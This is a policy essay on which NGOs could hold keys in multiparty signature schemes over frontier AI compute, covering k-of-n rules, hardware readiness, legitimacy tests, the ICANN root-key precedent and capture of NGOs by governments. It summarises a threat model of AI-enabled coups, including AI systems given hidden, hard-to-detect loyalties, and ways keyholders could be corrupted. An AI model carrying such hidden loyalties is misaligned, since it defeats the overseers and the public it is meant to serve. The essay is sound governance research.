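# Which NGOs could qualify to hold keys over frontier AI compute

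## What is a keyholder seat over AI compute, and why might an NGO hold one?

Frontier AI compute means the large clusters of specialised chips on which companies train and run the most capable AI models. One cluster can contain many thousands of chips, in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. People who study AI policy pay close attention to this hardware because, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects and a small number of firms dominate their production.

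Some researchers propose building an approval step into AI chips. A large job would run on a cluster only after several independent parties had each approved it with a cryptographic key, so no government, company or small group could use the cluster alone. A keyholder seat is a position whose holder controls one of those keys.

An NGO, or non-governmental organisation, is a non-profit body that is not part of a state, although people dispute the exact definition. No NGO, government or company holds a keyholder seat over AI compute, because nobody has built a system that needs the keys.

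### How a chip could wait for signatures

Keyholders use ordinary digital signatures. Each holder has a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key that anyone may see. The holder uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that holder and that file. The unusual part is putting this check inside an AI chip, where the chip's owner cannot easily remove it.

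In *Part II* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a way to give a group joint control over AI chips. A small security chip, which they call the guarantee processor, monitors what the AI chip does and can stop it. A protective enclosure surrounds the hardware and can disable it permanently if someone tries to break in. The guarantee processor accepts new rules only when enough members of a pre-specified group authorise them.

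Under a k-of-n rule, at least k of the n keyholders must sign. Suppose the rule is 5-of-7, so at least five of the seven keyholders must sign. The illustrative steps below combine features of several proposals.

1. A developer wants to start a training run. Its engineers write a request that names the model, the amount of computation, and the start and end dates.
2. The developer sends the request to all seven keyholders, with the evidence they need to judge it.
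3. Each keyholder that approves signs that exact request with its private key. If the developer later changes a single digit, the signatures no longer match.
4. The chips carry the seven public keys, which the manufacturer loaded during assembly. The guarantee processor checks each signature against them and counts the valid ones.
5. With five valid signatures the run starts. With four it does not.

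The run needs signatures from five of the seven keyholders, so three must refuse to block it, since two refusals would still leave five who can sign. In general, when k of n keyholders must sign, blocking takes n−k+1 refusals. (*Part III* of the same series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the number as n−k, which is one too few.) A keyholder who has lost the key or does not answer has the same effect as one who refuses.

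The number of signatures needed to approve and the number of refusals needed to block always add up to one more than the number of keyholders, so eight when there are seven. Requiring more signatures therefore makes blocking easier. Under a 6-of-7 rule, two refusals are enough to block, and under a 7-of-7 rule every keyholder has a veto.

Aarne and Petrie are mostly concerned with keys that control a standing set of rules inside the chips, though keys could also unlock individual jobs. One rule might be that no one may train a model above a certain size unless it passes safety checks. Keyholders would sign changes to the rules. Each version would expire after a period such as three months, and chips without a newer version or an extension would lock down. If keyholders refused to sign a change, the old rules would stay in force until they expired. If they also refused an extension, the chips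 would then lock down.

### Who holds the keys in the existing proposals

Sastry and colleagues call multiparty control speculative and say that perhaps only extreme scenarios could justify it. In their version, a chip would start work only after all the parties had signed. In a domestic system, those parties could be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. An NGO might count as an independent auditor, but Sastry and colleagues do not discuss this.

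The precedent for keyholder seats is the permissive action link, a security system on nuclear weapons that requires several authorised people to unlock a weapon before anyone can use it. This reduces the risk from one person's error or malice. But the people who unlock a nuclear weapon usually serve in one government's chain of command, whereas the purpose of spreading keys over AI compute is to have holders who answer to different authorities.

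Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be mainly states. In their basic design, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign, and smaller states might share one seat. They also consider a k-of-n vote in which some non-state bodies could take part, though they doubt that major states would accept a system in which the others could outvote them. Their example of a non-state body is a major multinational company, which might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. They do not mention NGOs. This fits their account, in which seats go to those with bargaining power, since NGOs have little.

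Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses shared control in terms of trust between developers. Their simplest example is a computer that needs passwords from several users before it will run a program. An institute worried about a rival's risk-taking might give the rival some control over the institute's AI system in return for the same control over the rival's. They warn that the power to shut down an AI system on which society depends "could easily be abused" if a malicious actor got hold of it. They argue that only highly secure and trustworthy institutions should have that power, and that others should be able to take it away from a holder they suspect of abuse.

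*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes the closest thing to an NGO seat. It presents a mathematical model in which the people affected by an AI agent decide how much compute the agent gets. According to the paper, whoever holds the signing key is the real governing authority. It suggests that representatives of the affected people could share the key, or that a regulator or an escrow agent could keep it. But the model excludes catastrophic and irreversible harms, which multiparty control of frontier compute is supposed to prevent.

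### How far the hardware has come

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI through hardware, from those that operators could deploy now to those that exist only as concepts. It puts multiparty control of training runs in the lowest class. Ansari had found no prototype as of April 2026. Designers had not settled how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond, how much delay the signatures would add, or who chooses the signatories, which is a political question that better chips will not resolve.

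Petrie and Aarne estimate that even a determined effort by a manufacturer would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Changing the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years until older chips no longer matter at the frontier. Retrofitted parts or new firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) would be quicker, but firmware would have to rely on the limited physical security that chips already have.

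The progress in late 2026 has been in location checking. Nvidia will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of its chips, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). In Congress, the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting smuggling. Negotiators were still working on it in mid-November as part of the annual defence bill, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

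Even this modest step has met resistance from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia, one of the association's members, privately told him it could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). A location check lets a company or a regulator find out where a chip is, but the chip can still run without anyone's signature.

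### The argument for a holder outside state and company

One reason to want several keyholders is the fear that one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes how that might happen. Rulers today need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and the risk that they will refuse limits what rulers can do. The paper argues that AI much more capable than that of early 2025 could remove this limit.

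A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey no one else. The leader of an AI project could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which each generation would pass on to the next until such systems controlled a country's weapons. Or a few executives and officials could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and hack other people's computers. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, the US government puts all frontier AI development under a single director, who makes every new system secretly loyal to himself and eventually orders combat robots to surround the White House.

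As part of its remedy, Forethought recommends spreading decisions over more actors through independent company boards, more than one leading AI project, agreements between countries, and contracts that let companies and governments veto each other's most dangerous plans. It does not propose NGO keyholders. It mentions civil society representatives only among the people with whom AI projects should share information where possible.

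Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely people to stage such a coup. If states and companies hold all the keys, people in those positions control every signature. Giving separate keys to a government and a company offers little protection if the government takes over the company or the two want the same thing. An NGO that depends on neither would have its own reasons to refuse to sign.

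Giving the other keys to foreign governments works well where rival states have agreed to share control. A coup leader in one country cannot sign for another, and rival states have strong reasons to refuse him. This does not help in a purely domestic system, where the regulator may answer to the head of state whom the keys should restrain. It also fails where the governments all want something their citizens should fear, such as better surveillance tools.

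NGOs' power to block a plan also depends on how many seats they hold. Under a 5-of-7 rule, one or two NGOs cannot stop the other keyholders from acting together, since at least five signatures remain. They can block a plan only if other keyholders also refuse, bringing the total to at least three refusals. To block a joint plan by states and companies on their own, NGOs would need three of the seven seats, a much larger demand than a token seat.

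A key also would not help against everything Forethought describes. A training run that plants a hidden loyalty may look like any other run, and Forethought expects such loyalties to be very hard to detect, even for auditors. A keyholder without expert help would approve the run in good faith. A leader who controls the police could also arrest the keyholders, or take the chips and try to defeat the mechanism.

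### The case against adding NGOs

Aarne and Petrie warn that a larger group of approvers takes longer to agree, which could be serious when the technology changes so fast. Sastry and colleagues raise a broader concern that well-meant efforts to give many parties a veto have often blocked useful projects, including some that served the aims of those who wanted the veto. Both objections are strongest when every keyholder must sign. If only five of seven must sign, one slow NGO causes no delay as long as five others are ready.

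Leaks are harder to deal with. Keyholders cannot judge a training run without knowing something about it, and Sastry and colleagues note that the details may be commercially or personally sensitive. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. Until such proofs work for large training runs, every new keyholder is another possible source of leaks, and a small charity would have to protect sensitive material from foreign intelligence services.

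An attacker can also corrupt a keyholder through a bribe, a threat or a planted employee. Adding an eighth seat to a 5-of-7 system helps the attacker whichever way the designer adjusts the rule. If five signatures still suffice, the number of different groups of five that could approve a request rises from 21 to 56. If the designer requires six signatures, three refusals still block a request, and the number of different groups of three that could do so rises from 35 to 56. Giving an NGO one of the existing seven seats avoids this increase. The swap then makes the system harder to corrupt only if the NGO is harder to corrupt than the holder it replaces, whether it qualifies through expertise, public support or independence.

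### Two ways a bad keyholder does harm

A bad keyholder can wrongly approve a dangerous training run or a loosened safety rule. It can also hold up valuable research or an urgent security fix by refusing approval. Where the chips need regular renewal, a wrongful refusal can shut them down.

Under a 5-of-7 rule, an attacker needs five keys to force a wrongful approval but only three to force a wrongful block. Most of the worry about AI takeovers concerns wrongful approval, but a block is easier to force, and states could have strong reasons to attempt it. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. It could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign any further updates, while its own kept running. A keyholder could also withhold its signature to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group of approvers, such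 as a majority, extend the current rules when the full group cannot agree. But if that group is too small, its members could secretly extend the old rules for their own data centres after everyone had agreed to stricter ones.

The choice of NGOs is a security problem because a state may control some of them. A government-organised NGO, or GONGO, has the legal form of an independent body but is set up or controlled by a state. If a government openly holds one of the seven keys and controls two GONGOs that hold one each, it has three refusals, enough to block every request by itself, even though all seven keyholders are independent on paper.

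A government can also remove keyholders it dislikes. A foreign-agent law makes organisations register, carry a label or accept limits because they receive foreign money or officials say they are under foreign influence. If an NGO must be in good legal standing at home to hold a key, an honest critic could lose its seat under such a law. The empty seat counts as a refusal until someone fills it, and two more refusals are enough to block.

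## What should an organisation have to show to qualify?

An NGO that asks for a key has to explain why it should help decide what other people may run on their own machines. Nobody elected it, and it has little bargaining power. It could argue that it answers to its members, that it understands AI, that it is independent of the governments and companies it would check, or that everyone trusts its people to follow a procedure.

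*NGO Legitimacy* (Edwards, 2003) gives a similar list for NGOs that want a hearing in international debates. They usually rely on a mix of representation, expertise, compliance with the law and a moral claim to promote the public interest. The legal and moral claims would do little to distinguish between applicants for a key, because a government can write non-profit law to favour its friends and exclude its critics, and every applicant will say that it serves the public. The list does not include independence as a separate ground. An NGO can speak usefully to a government that funds it, but it will find it much harder to refuse to sign when that government asks.

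### Members who can remove the leaders

A key gives its holder power over strangers, and the democratic argument is that anyone with such power should be accountable to somebody. By this argument, an NGO qualifies only if its members choose its leaders, can dismiss them, and know how they have used the key. Suppose an NGO has 100,000 members who elect its board every two years. A director who signs a dangerous request in return for a favour may lose the post at the next election, and anyone who wants lasting control of the NGO has to win over its voters as well as its director.

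An NGO's members will find it hard to judge how it has used its key, because it will see confidential details of training runs that they may not be allowed to read. The body that admits and removes keyholders (the key body) could require each keyholder to publish its votes immediately and its reasons after a delay.

An NGO's membership is also weak evidence that it represents anyone else. A large training run could affect billions of people, and those who join an AI organisation are a small and unusual group. The NGO may reply that it speaks for the wider public too, but nobody can check this the way they would check a membership list. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, explains that representation is a claim someone makes about a group and about who can stand for it. The claimant chooses how to describe the group, which can accept or reject the description. At the 2005 British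 election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard presented the British people as deeply concerned about immigration, and a large part of the electorate did not accept this. Similarly, one AI group could describe the public as frightened of losing control to machines while another described the same public as impatient for new medicines, and each would look like the natural spokesman for the public it had described.

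Anyone can claim to represent other people. An article from the Political Studies Association lists some who have, including the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Behring Breivik, who said he represented a resistance movement.

Saward does not conclude that only elected representatives count, and Montanaro argues that self-appointed ones can represent people democratically, though they do not always do so. In Saward's account, when someone claims to represent a group, its members can dispute the claim, but it can also silence them because someone already seems to be speaking for them. Giving the claimant a key would make the silencing worse, since there are few seats and a rival who speaks for the same people cannot have the same one. An applicant that claims to represent the public should therefore have to name the group it means, and the key body should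 give that group time to object.

The easiest way to fake a membership is to pay people's dues. If joining costs ten dollars a year, a sponsor can enrol 100,000 people for a million dollars a year, which is a small sum for a state. A government may not need to pay, since it can tell civil servants or students to join. An auditor would still find real people, a correct count and an honest ballot. The key body could count only members who joined before anyone knew the NGO would apply, although a patient government could start enrolling people before then.

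### Knowledge of what a training run would do

A signature means little if the signer cannot follow the evidence. Someone has to read the developer's safety tests, notice what they leave out, and judge whether the finished model could, for example, help an amateur make a weapon. If none of the other keyholders can do this, an expert NGO would improve the decision.

Edwards writes that NGOs that rely on expertise must be able to show how they reached their positions and how rigorous the work was. A key body could go further and test applicants by giving each one the paperwork for an invented training run with several hidden flaws and seeing who finds them. Without such a test, an applicant can look expert enough to meet most written criteria by putting a few professors on an advisory board and commissioning some reports, even if the professors never see a request.

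Real research does not guarantee good judgement either. *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (Rubenstein, 2014) examines the unusual influence of two NGOs, ENOUGH and Global Witness, over Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010. They led the campaign for the section and helped to write it. It required companies to show that the minerals in their products either did not come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or had not contributed to the conflict there. Academics and activists in both countries warned that mining companies would leave, tens of thousands of miners would lose their jobs, and the fighting would continue because minerals were only a minor cause of it.

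Rubenstein thinks those predictions seem largely to have come true, though ENOUGH disagrees. Yet Global Witness had published or linked to several reports on the region, including a survey of seven mining communities. Critics argued that the two NGOs also had financial and institutional reasons to believe that minerals drove the war. Similarly, if an AI organisation's donors give because they fear one particular danger, its staff have a reason to see that danger in every request. A key body could ask whether the applicant has ever published a finding that hurt its own campaign.

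Expertise is also a better reason to ask an NGO for advice than to give it a key. The other keyholders could consult an expert NGO and then decide for themselves. Giving it a key as well would be meant to guard against the risk that they might ignore good advice because they want the run to go ahead. An NGO that wants the run to go ahead for the same reasons would not reduce that risk, however much it knows.

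### Independence from the other keyholders

Courts can stop a government without claiming to represent anyone. People accept this partly because judges are supposed to have no stake in the case, and an NGO could argue for a key on the same ground of independence. If heads of state and company executives are the people most likely to misuse frontier AI, as Forethought argues, at least some keyholders should be independent of them. Independence is the best of the four grounds for giving an NGO the power to refuse, because it addresses the reason for having several keyholders.

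A key body can test an organisation's independence in two ways. A funding test covers where the organisation's money comes from and how much each source gives. A control test covers who appoints, directs or can overrule its leaders. Both tests have to take account of who holds the other keys. An NGO that depends on Norwegian government grants might be a good check on an American company but a poor one on the Norwegian government. If a Norwegian ministry later received a key, the NGO would become less independent of the other keyholders, even if its own funding and leadership stayed the same.

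Holders also need to be independent of each other. Suppose a 5-of-7 system has three NGO seats, and all three NGOs depend on one foundation. The foundation can block every request by threatening to stop its grants. Each NGO might still pass a test that covered only its ties to states and AI companies.

The easiest way for an NGO to fake independence is to take money through an intermediary. If a ministry gives money to a foundation that passes it on to the NGO, the NGO's accounts show a private grant. An honest applicant also has difficulty proving its independence, because it has to show that there is no hidden outside influence. Even if it discloses who paid for this year's work, it cannot prove that nobody has promised its director a job next year.

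A key body would also need to test knowledge, because someone with a private income and ill-informed views would pass both tests of independence.

### Whether a case for speaking is also a case for blocking

Most arguments for admitting NGOs to international bodies concern a right to speak. Edwards sees voicing an opinion as the foundation of participatory democracy, and people who speak out need not formally represent anyone. Negotiating a treaty is different, because elected governments need formal rules for reaching a decision. NGOs that exert pressure across borders can easily slip from "voice" to "vote", since few global institutions keep the two apart. In a related article for the Foreign Policy Centre, he says NGOs want more of a voice in global governance and do not insist on a vote. Johns, a critic of NGOs' legitimacy in international forums, writes that their claims to a part in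 public policy need to be "substantially qualified", unlike a domestic voter's.

Freedom of speech gives no one a right to a keyholder seat. An audience can ignore or answer an NGO's bad speech, but a refused signature counts even if it persuades nobody. Hearing one more speaker also takes only a few minutes, whereas giving one NGO a key may mean denying one to another. The wish to hear many points of view does not justify a seat either, because keyholders could hear a hundred organisations before voting.

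The people who suffer from an NGO's mistake may also have no connection with it. Rubenstein quotes Edwards as saying that if the groups that protested against global trade talks in Seattle were wrong about trade, poor farmers who had never heard of them would suffer. A wrongful refusal by a keyholder could similarly delay a medicine for patients who do not know the keyholder exists.

Edwards also values NGOs because they add checks and balances to the international system, and this argument does support letting them block as well as speak. It supports giving them a key more strongly than giving them a voice, because a check that governments can always ignore is weak. But it applies only to independent NGOs, not to every group with something to say.

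Calling one seat a "veto" can also exaggerate its power. Under a 5-of-7 rule, a single NGO decides the outcome only when exactly four of the other six holders have signed. It would have a full veto only if every holder had to sign.

Still, even one vote in seven is too many under Edwards's argument. Defenders of an NGO seat can fairly object that many governments and all companies are unelected too, but this does not give the NGO any authority. The better answer is that the NGO's authority has to come from outside, as a judge's does. If elected legislatures agreed to a treaty or law that created the seat, the NGO would need to prove that it is fit to do a defined job rather than that it speaks for the public.

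### Judging a holder by what it does with power

Rubenstein argues that it is better to ask whether a large charity misuses its power. She thinks "Who elected Oxfam?", which *The Economist* once asked, is the wrong question, because NGOs do many things besides representing people, and most deny that they represent anyone. A search of the websites of fifteen of the largest humanitarian and development organisations found none that claimed to represent poor or marginalised people. Critics who accuse such an organisation of representing people badly can end up arguing about whether it was representing them at all.

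She calls that power quasi-governmental, because NGOs influence the policies of institutions that can force people to obey. A keyholder would have a more direct form of it, and the four kinds of misuse she describes fit keyholders fairly well.

The most serious harm is to the basic interests of poor or marginalised people, which a keyholder could damage through a wrongful block or approval.

An NGO can also crowd out people who have a better claim to be heard. ENOUGH and Global Witness influenced the choice of speakers at official hearings on the minerals rule, and few Congolese people were heard. Similarly, a well-known charity from London or Washington that accepted the only NGO key might keep out an organisation closer to the people AI would affect most.

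Her third misuse, which is harder to avoid, is building up or keeping a "capacity for arbitrary interference", meaning the power to affect people significantly without any pressure to take their interests into account. An organisation can do this without ever using the power. Eric Kajemba, a Congolese civil society leader, said that his colleagues were unhappy with the two NGOs but found them very influential and were ready to work with them. Rubenstein takes this as a possible sign that the NGOs' influence alone constrained local groups. People who depend on someone's goodwill have a reason to flatter them, so a developer that needs a signature every few months would have a reason to sponsor the keyholder's conferences and hire its staff. An NGO that was independent when it was admitted could lose its independence as a result.

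The fourth misuse is a "lowball" offer, which takes advantage of a weaker partner's lack of alternatives. A rich NGO with a key might invite poorer ones to advise it on terms they would refuse if they had their own money.

An NGO's power can be restrained by means other than elections. In 2011 Oxfam and three Ghanaian NGOs reported that Ghana's national health insurance might cover as little as 18 per cent of the population, whereas the insurance authority had implied 62 per cent. The authority attacked the report, the World Bank answered it with its own study, and the authority later changed its method and produced a much lower estimate. Oxfam could not impose its view, because Ghana had a working democracy and many people ready to argue. This suggests that the process for choosing key holders should consider what would restrain a holder as well as what the holder is like. The key body could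 require written reasons for every refusal, limit holders' terms, and set up an independent panel to remove a holder that abuses its position.

Restraints that prevent a key holder from refusing without good reason can also prevent justified refusals. If the government that wants a training run controls the panel, the NGO will learn to approve runs even when it has good reason to refuse. Rubenstein did not have to solve this problem because she was writing about organisations that influence decisions, not ones with formal power to block them. She also presents her principles as a starting point drawn from only two cases.

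### What the United Nations asks of NGOs

The best-known written test for NGOs is resolution 1996/31 of the United Nations Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), which sets the conditions for consultative status. This accreditation lets an NGO attend and speak at many UN meetings. Houghton's *A Puzzle for International Law* reports that the Council had admitted 41 NGOs in 1946 and that the number had passed 3,900 by about 2014.

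Consultative status brings limited rights. ECOSOC's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996) lets NGOs with special status, the category for those with expertise in a few fields, observe the Council's public meetings and circulate statements of up to 500 words. Paragraph 18 distinguishes consultation from participation, which even states outside the Council have only without a vote. The drafters were deciding whom the Council should listen to, which explains much of the looseness in their requirements.

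Paragraph 9 requires an organisation to have recognised standing in its field or be of a representative character. These alternatives reflect the two purposes in paragraph 20, obtaining expert advice and letting important parts of public opinion express their views. A small institute with no members can therefore qualify, as can a mass movement with no technical knowledge. Paragraph 9 does not specify whose recognition counts, so friendly organisations could vouch for each other. An applicant for a key should have to show that it can judge a training run, however large its following.

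Paragraph 10 requires the organisation to have a headquarters, an executive officer and a democratically adopted constitution, and to deposit a copy of the constitution with the UN Secretary-General. A conference, congress or other representative body must make policy, and the executive must answer to that body. This is the easiest requirement to fake because the paragraph sets no minimum size, so ten people could adopt a constitution and call themselves a congress. A constitution can still help an investigator check later whether the organisation follows its own rules.

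Paragraph 11 adds that the organisation must have authority to speak for its members, though it has to produce evidence only if somebody asks.

Paragraph 12 requires members to have effective control over an organisation's policies and actions, through voting rights or "other appropriate democratic and transparent decision-making processes". How demanding this is depends on how the alternative to voting is read. The wording has to be vague to accommodate the many charities that have no voting members and a board that appoints its own successors. A strict reading would exclude these charities, but a reading generous enough to include them would require little control by members.

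The same paragraph defines an NGO as an organisation of this kind that no governmental entity or intergovernmental agreement established. The definition depends on who founded the organisation, but for holding a key, what matters is who controls it now. A government can ask a retired minister and some friends to register an association, and then choose its director every year. The association would still meet the definition because, formally, private citizens established it. The definition can also wrongly exclude an organisation, such as a research institute that a government founded fifty years ago and has long since stopped controlling.

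Even members openly appointed by a government are acceptable, provided that their membership "does not interfere with the free expression of views". Checking this would require noticing the opinions that an organisation keeps to itself, which outsiders can rarely do. A key body would do better to ask who can currently appoint, dismiss or instruct the organisation's leaders, and to treat any government power to do so as a reason for refusal.

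Under paragraph 13, the organisation's basic resources must come mainly from its national affiliates, other component parts or individual members. It must disclose the amounts and donors of voluntary contributions. It must also declare any direct or indirect government support, record it in its accounts and use it for purposes that fit the aims of the UN.

An organisation that gets its money elsewhere can still qualify if the UN's Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations accepts its reasons for doing so. The drafters had good reason to allow this exception, because many research groups depend on foundation grants and a strict rule would have excluded them along with fake NGOs. But the paragraph sets no limit on government funding, so an NGO funded entirely by a ministry could also declare this, explain it and be admitted.

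Other gaps are less obvious. A billionaire who joins as an individual member can fund nearly everything, and the money still comes from a member. A national affiliate can pass on money from its own government. The organisation is supposed to declare such indirect support, but if it doesn't, the Committee may not find out. Declarations go to the Committee, so other NGOs and journalists may never see them. A funding test for keyholders would have to trace each large sum to its original source, and the key body would have to publish the results.

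How strictly the paragraphs apply depends on the Committee's member states. Houghton studied the Committee's decisions on more than 400 NGOs in January 2014 and found that the member states asked more about the interests an NGO represented than about how it governed itself.

This looseness does limited damage at the UN, where a government-controlled organisation that gets in is one of several thousand and gains only the right to attend meetings and circulate short statements. But under a 5-of-7 rule, one bad keyholder could supply one of the three refusals needed to block any request.

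### The volunteers who hold the internet's root key

Unelected outsiders hold working cryptographic credentials in one well-established system, the domain name system, which finds the numerical address for each web address someone types. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the answer, and a single root key sits at the top of this chain of signatures. According to ICANN's *Inside the Room*, if the chain failed, users could end up on malicious sites without realising it.

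ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, shares control of the root key with volunteers called Trusted Community Representatives. IANA, the ICANN service that manages the root, currently lists 21 of them and a further 12 in reserve in *Trusted Community Representatives*. Fourteen are cryptographic officers, seven assigned to each of two secure facilities. The other seven hold shares of a key that can restore a backup after a disaster. The 21 come from 17 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka, China and the United States.

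They serve as individuals. No NGO has a seat, and IANA does not ask whom the volunteers represent in any electoral sense. There are seven selection criteria in IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*. In short, candidates must:

- have integrity, objectivity and intelligence, with a reputation for sound judgement;
- understand the domain name system and the effect that the signing process could have on the internet;
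- contribute to cultural and geographic diversity;
- be familiar with the organisations, standards and users that make up the internet;
- serve without pay;
- communicate in written and spoken English;
- not come from an organisation affiliated with the management of the root, which means ICANN, its affiliate PTI, or the company Verisign.

IANA does not treat strong technical knowledge as the main consideration when choosing officers. It may have candidates' backgrounds checked, and it offers travel costs and a stipend. It can retire an officer who has served for more than five years, and dismiss one who attends no ceremonies in a year. The exclusion for affiliation was wider in the first call for volunteers, when ICANN (2010) also barred anyone affiliated with the US Department of Commerce.

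The work is simple. An officer travels to the facility with the key to a safe-deposit box that contains a smart card. Three of the seven cards at a site activate the device that holds the root key. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publishes, so the protection comes from physical custody and from the people watching. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* describes how staff follow a written script while a witness records every departure from it. The root key may sign only one kind of record. Afterwards the officers tell the wider technical community whether ICANN did everything properly.

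The officers follow a procedure fixed in advance, so trusting them doesn't require agreeing with their politics or asking who elected them. They need to be honest, turn up and speak out if something goes wrong. They also have little power to obstruct. Five of a site's seven officers would have to stay away to prevent the key from being used there, and IANA requires emergency procedures in case too few are available.

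An intelligence service could fake this kind of trustworthiness by having an engineer spend ten years on standards committees, earn the respect of colleagues and then volunteer. It could also approach an existing holder, since the holders' names and countries are public. The written exclusion covers people from ICANN, PTI and Verisign but not government employees, so IANA would have to reject a government agent on other grounds. IANA also chooses the volunteers who scrutinise it and keeps its discussions of candidates confidential.

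These weaknesses matter less because the ceremony leaves little room for discretion, and everyone present can compare what happens with the script. There is no such script for approving a training run. Two honest experts could read the same safety tests and disagree about whether to sign, so a bribed keyholder could give the same reasons as an honest one. Keyholders also wouldn't build up a good reputation in the same way, because nobody finds out whether a run they refused would have been dangerous, and if a model they approved proves harmful, the discovery may come too late.

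Part of the work could still follow the root-key model. In Aarne and Petrie's design, keyholders regularly renew the rules that govern the chips. When the rules stay the same, a volunteer could check that only the file's expiry date has changed, then sign it. When the rules change, someone has to judge whether the new version is safe, and a checklist would only move that judgement to whoever writes the checklist. Holders who vote on changes would therefore need to pass tests of knowledge and independence, because years of punctual attendance at ceremonies would not show that they can judge safety.

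## How do governments get their own organisations accepted as NGOs?

A government can create a friendly NGO by setting up a real association, with a constitution, an office and staff who do useful work, and then deciding who runs it. The paperwork would be genuine, so a key body that checked only that would find nothing wrong.

The best-documented cases are Chinese government-organised NGOs (GONGOs) with consultative status at the UN, but other states have GONGOs there too. *China's Efforts to Block Civil Society Access to the United Nations* (Viana David, 2025), a report for the International Service for Human Rights, also mentions GONGOs from India, Pakistan, Cuba, Sri Lanka, Iran and Israel that attend the UN Human Rights Council. In Uzbekistan, a local research institute classes 66 per cent of civil society organisations as GONGOs, and government decrees created almost half of those.

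### How a government makes a GONGO and uses its seat

The Chinese Communist Party's International Liaison Department handles relations with foreign political parties and gathers intelligence on them. In 1981 it set up the Chinese Association for International Understanding, which gained UN consultative status in 2003. The UN's definition of an NGO excludes bodies set up by a governmental entity, but a party department can argue that it isn't a governmental entity, even in a country the party governs.

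The founders then choose the leaders, so they can choose people who don't need instructions. In 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published a study of Chinese NGOs at the UN. Its most extreme example was an NGO whose secretary-general was also the human rights director of the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department. A former secretary-general had also held both jobs.

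Some organisations state in their constitutions who controls them. The China Foundation for Human Rights Development, for example, names the propaganda department as its "competent authority". ICIJ found that 53 of the Chinese organisations publicly pledged loyalty to the Party, and that 12 let it intervene in decisions such as approving large donations or appointing leaders.

A foreign examiner may never see the clause in a Chinese organisation's charter that requires loyalty to the Communist Party. *UPR Stakeholders' Submissions Flooded with PRC-Sympathetic Reports*, by the staff of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, covers 41 mainland organisations that had sent the UN favourable reports on China. The staff found charters online for 27 of them, and 24 of those had a loyalty clause. The UN Association of China had posted its 2018 charter in Chinese and English, but the English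 version left the clause out. The commission is part of the US government, a rival of China's, but anyone who reads Chinese can check the charters.

The organisation then applies for consultative status by sending the UN its charter, registration certificate and latest accounts. It also states in a questionnaire whether government officials sit on its board or executive team and how much government money it receives. UN staff do some basic vetting before the diplomats on the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations consider the application.

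China helps its organisations apply for UN consultative status. Its foreign ministry said in 2020 that it had "vigorously supported and guided" domestic NGOs to go global at the UN. Since 2021, provincial and municipal governments have run seminars and step-by-step online tutorials on how to apply. By April 2025, 106 organisations with headquarters in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan had consultative status, almost twice as many as in 2018. According to Viana David, a quarter of them gained it in 2022 and 2023.

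Coaching does not prove that a government controls an NGO. ISHR, which is very critical of GONGOs, publishes its own guide to the same committee and trains activists to work with the UN. But a body choosing keyholders should expect state-backed applicants to have excellent paperwork, perhaps better than that of a small independent group with no lawyer.

Once admitted, the organisations speak often at the Human Rights Council. Three Chinese NGOs were on the Council's speakers' lists in 2018. In 2024 there were 33, and they appeared about 300 times. ICIJ reviewed their statements over those years and found none that criticised China. When the Council adopted the results of its review of China in June 2024, only ten NGOs could speak, and five were Chinese GONGOs. One speaker, who represented a crafts council and an ethnic minority association, praised China's support for handicrafts and complained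 of attempts to "smear our efforts".

A seat also gives access to people and information. In March 2024 ISHR arranged a confidential meeting between activists and the UN's human rights chief. Shortly before it began, four people who said they were from the "Guangdong Human Rights Association" arrived uninvited and asked about it. Two Uyghur activists who had stepped outside then reported that someone in a black van seemed to be photographing them, and the four visitors left in the same van. ISHR identified one visitor as a woman who had spoken at the Council days earlier for the China Society for Human Rights Studies, the most active of the Chinese GONGOs. She told ICIJ that she could not remember whether she had gone to the office.

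A GONGO with a key could similarly pass confidential evidence about other countries' training runs to its government, even if it never cast a dishonest vote.

Diplomats told Viana David that Chinese GONGOs were easy to recognise and not very convincing, and one warned against overstating their impact. But a GONGO that held a key would not need to convince anyone for its signature to count.

### Organisations that move towards or away from the state

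*Conceptualizing Government-Organized Non-Governmental Organizations* (Hasmath, Hildebrandt and Hsu, 2019) sorts organisations by who founded them and how strong their ties to government are now. It uses both criteria because some organisations founded by governments have become independent, while some founded by private citizens now depend on a government. Ties to government can be economic, such as grants and service contracts, or political, such as needing an official sponsor to register.

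| | A government founded it | A government did not found it |
|---|---|---|
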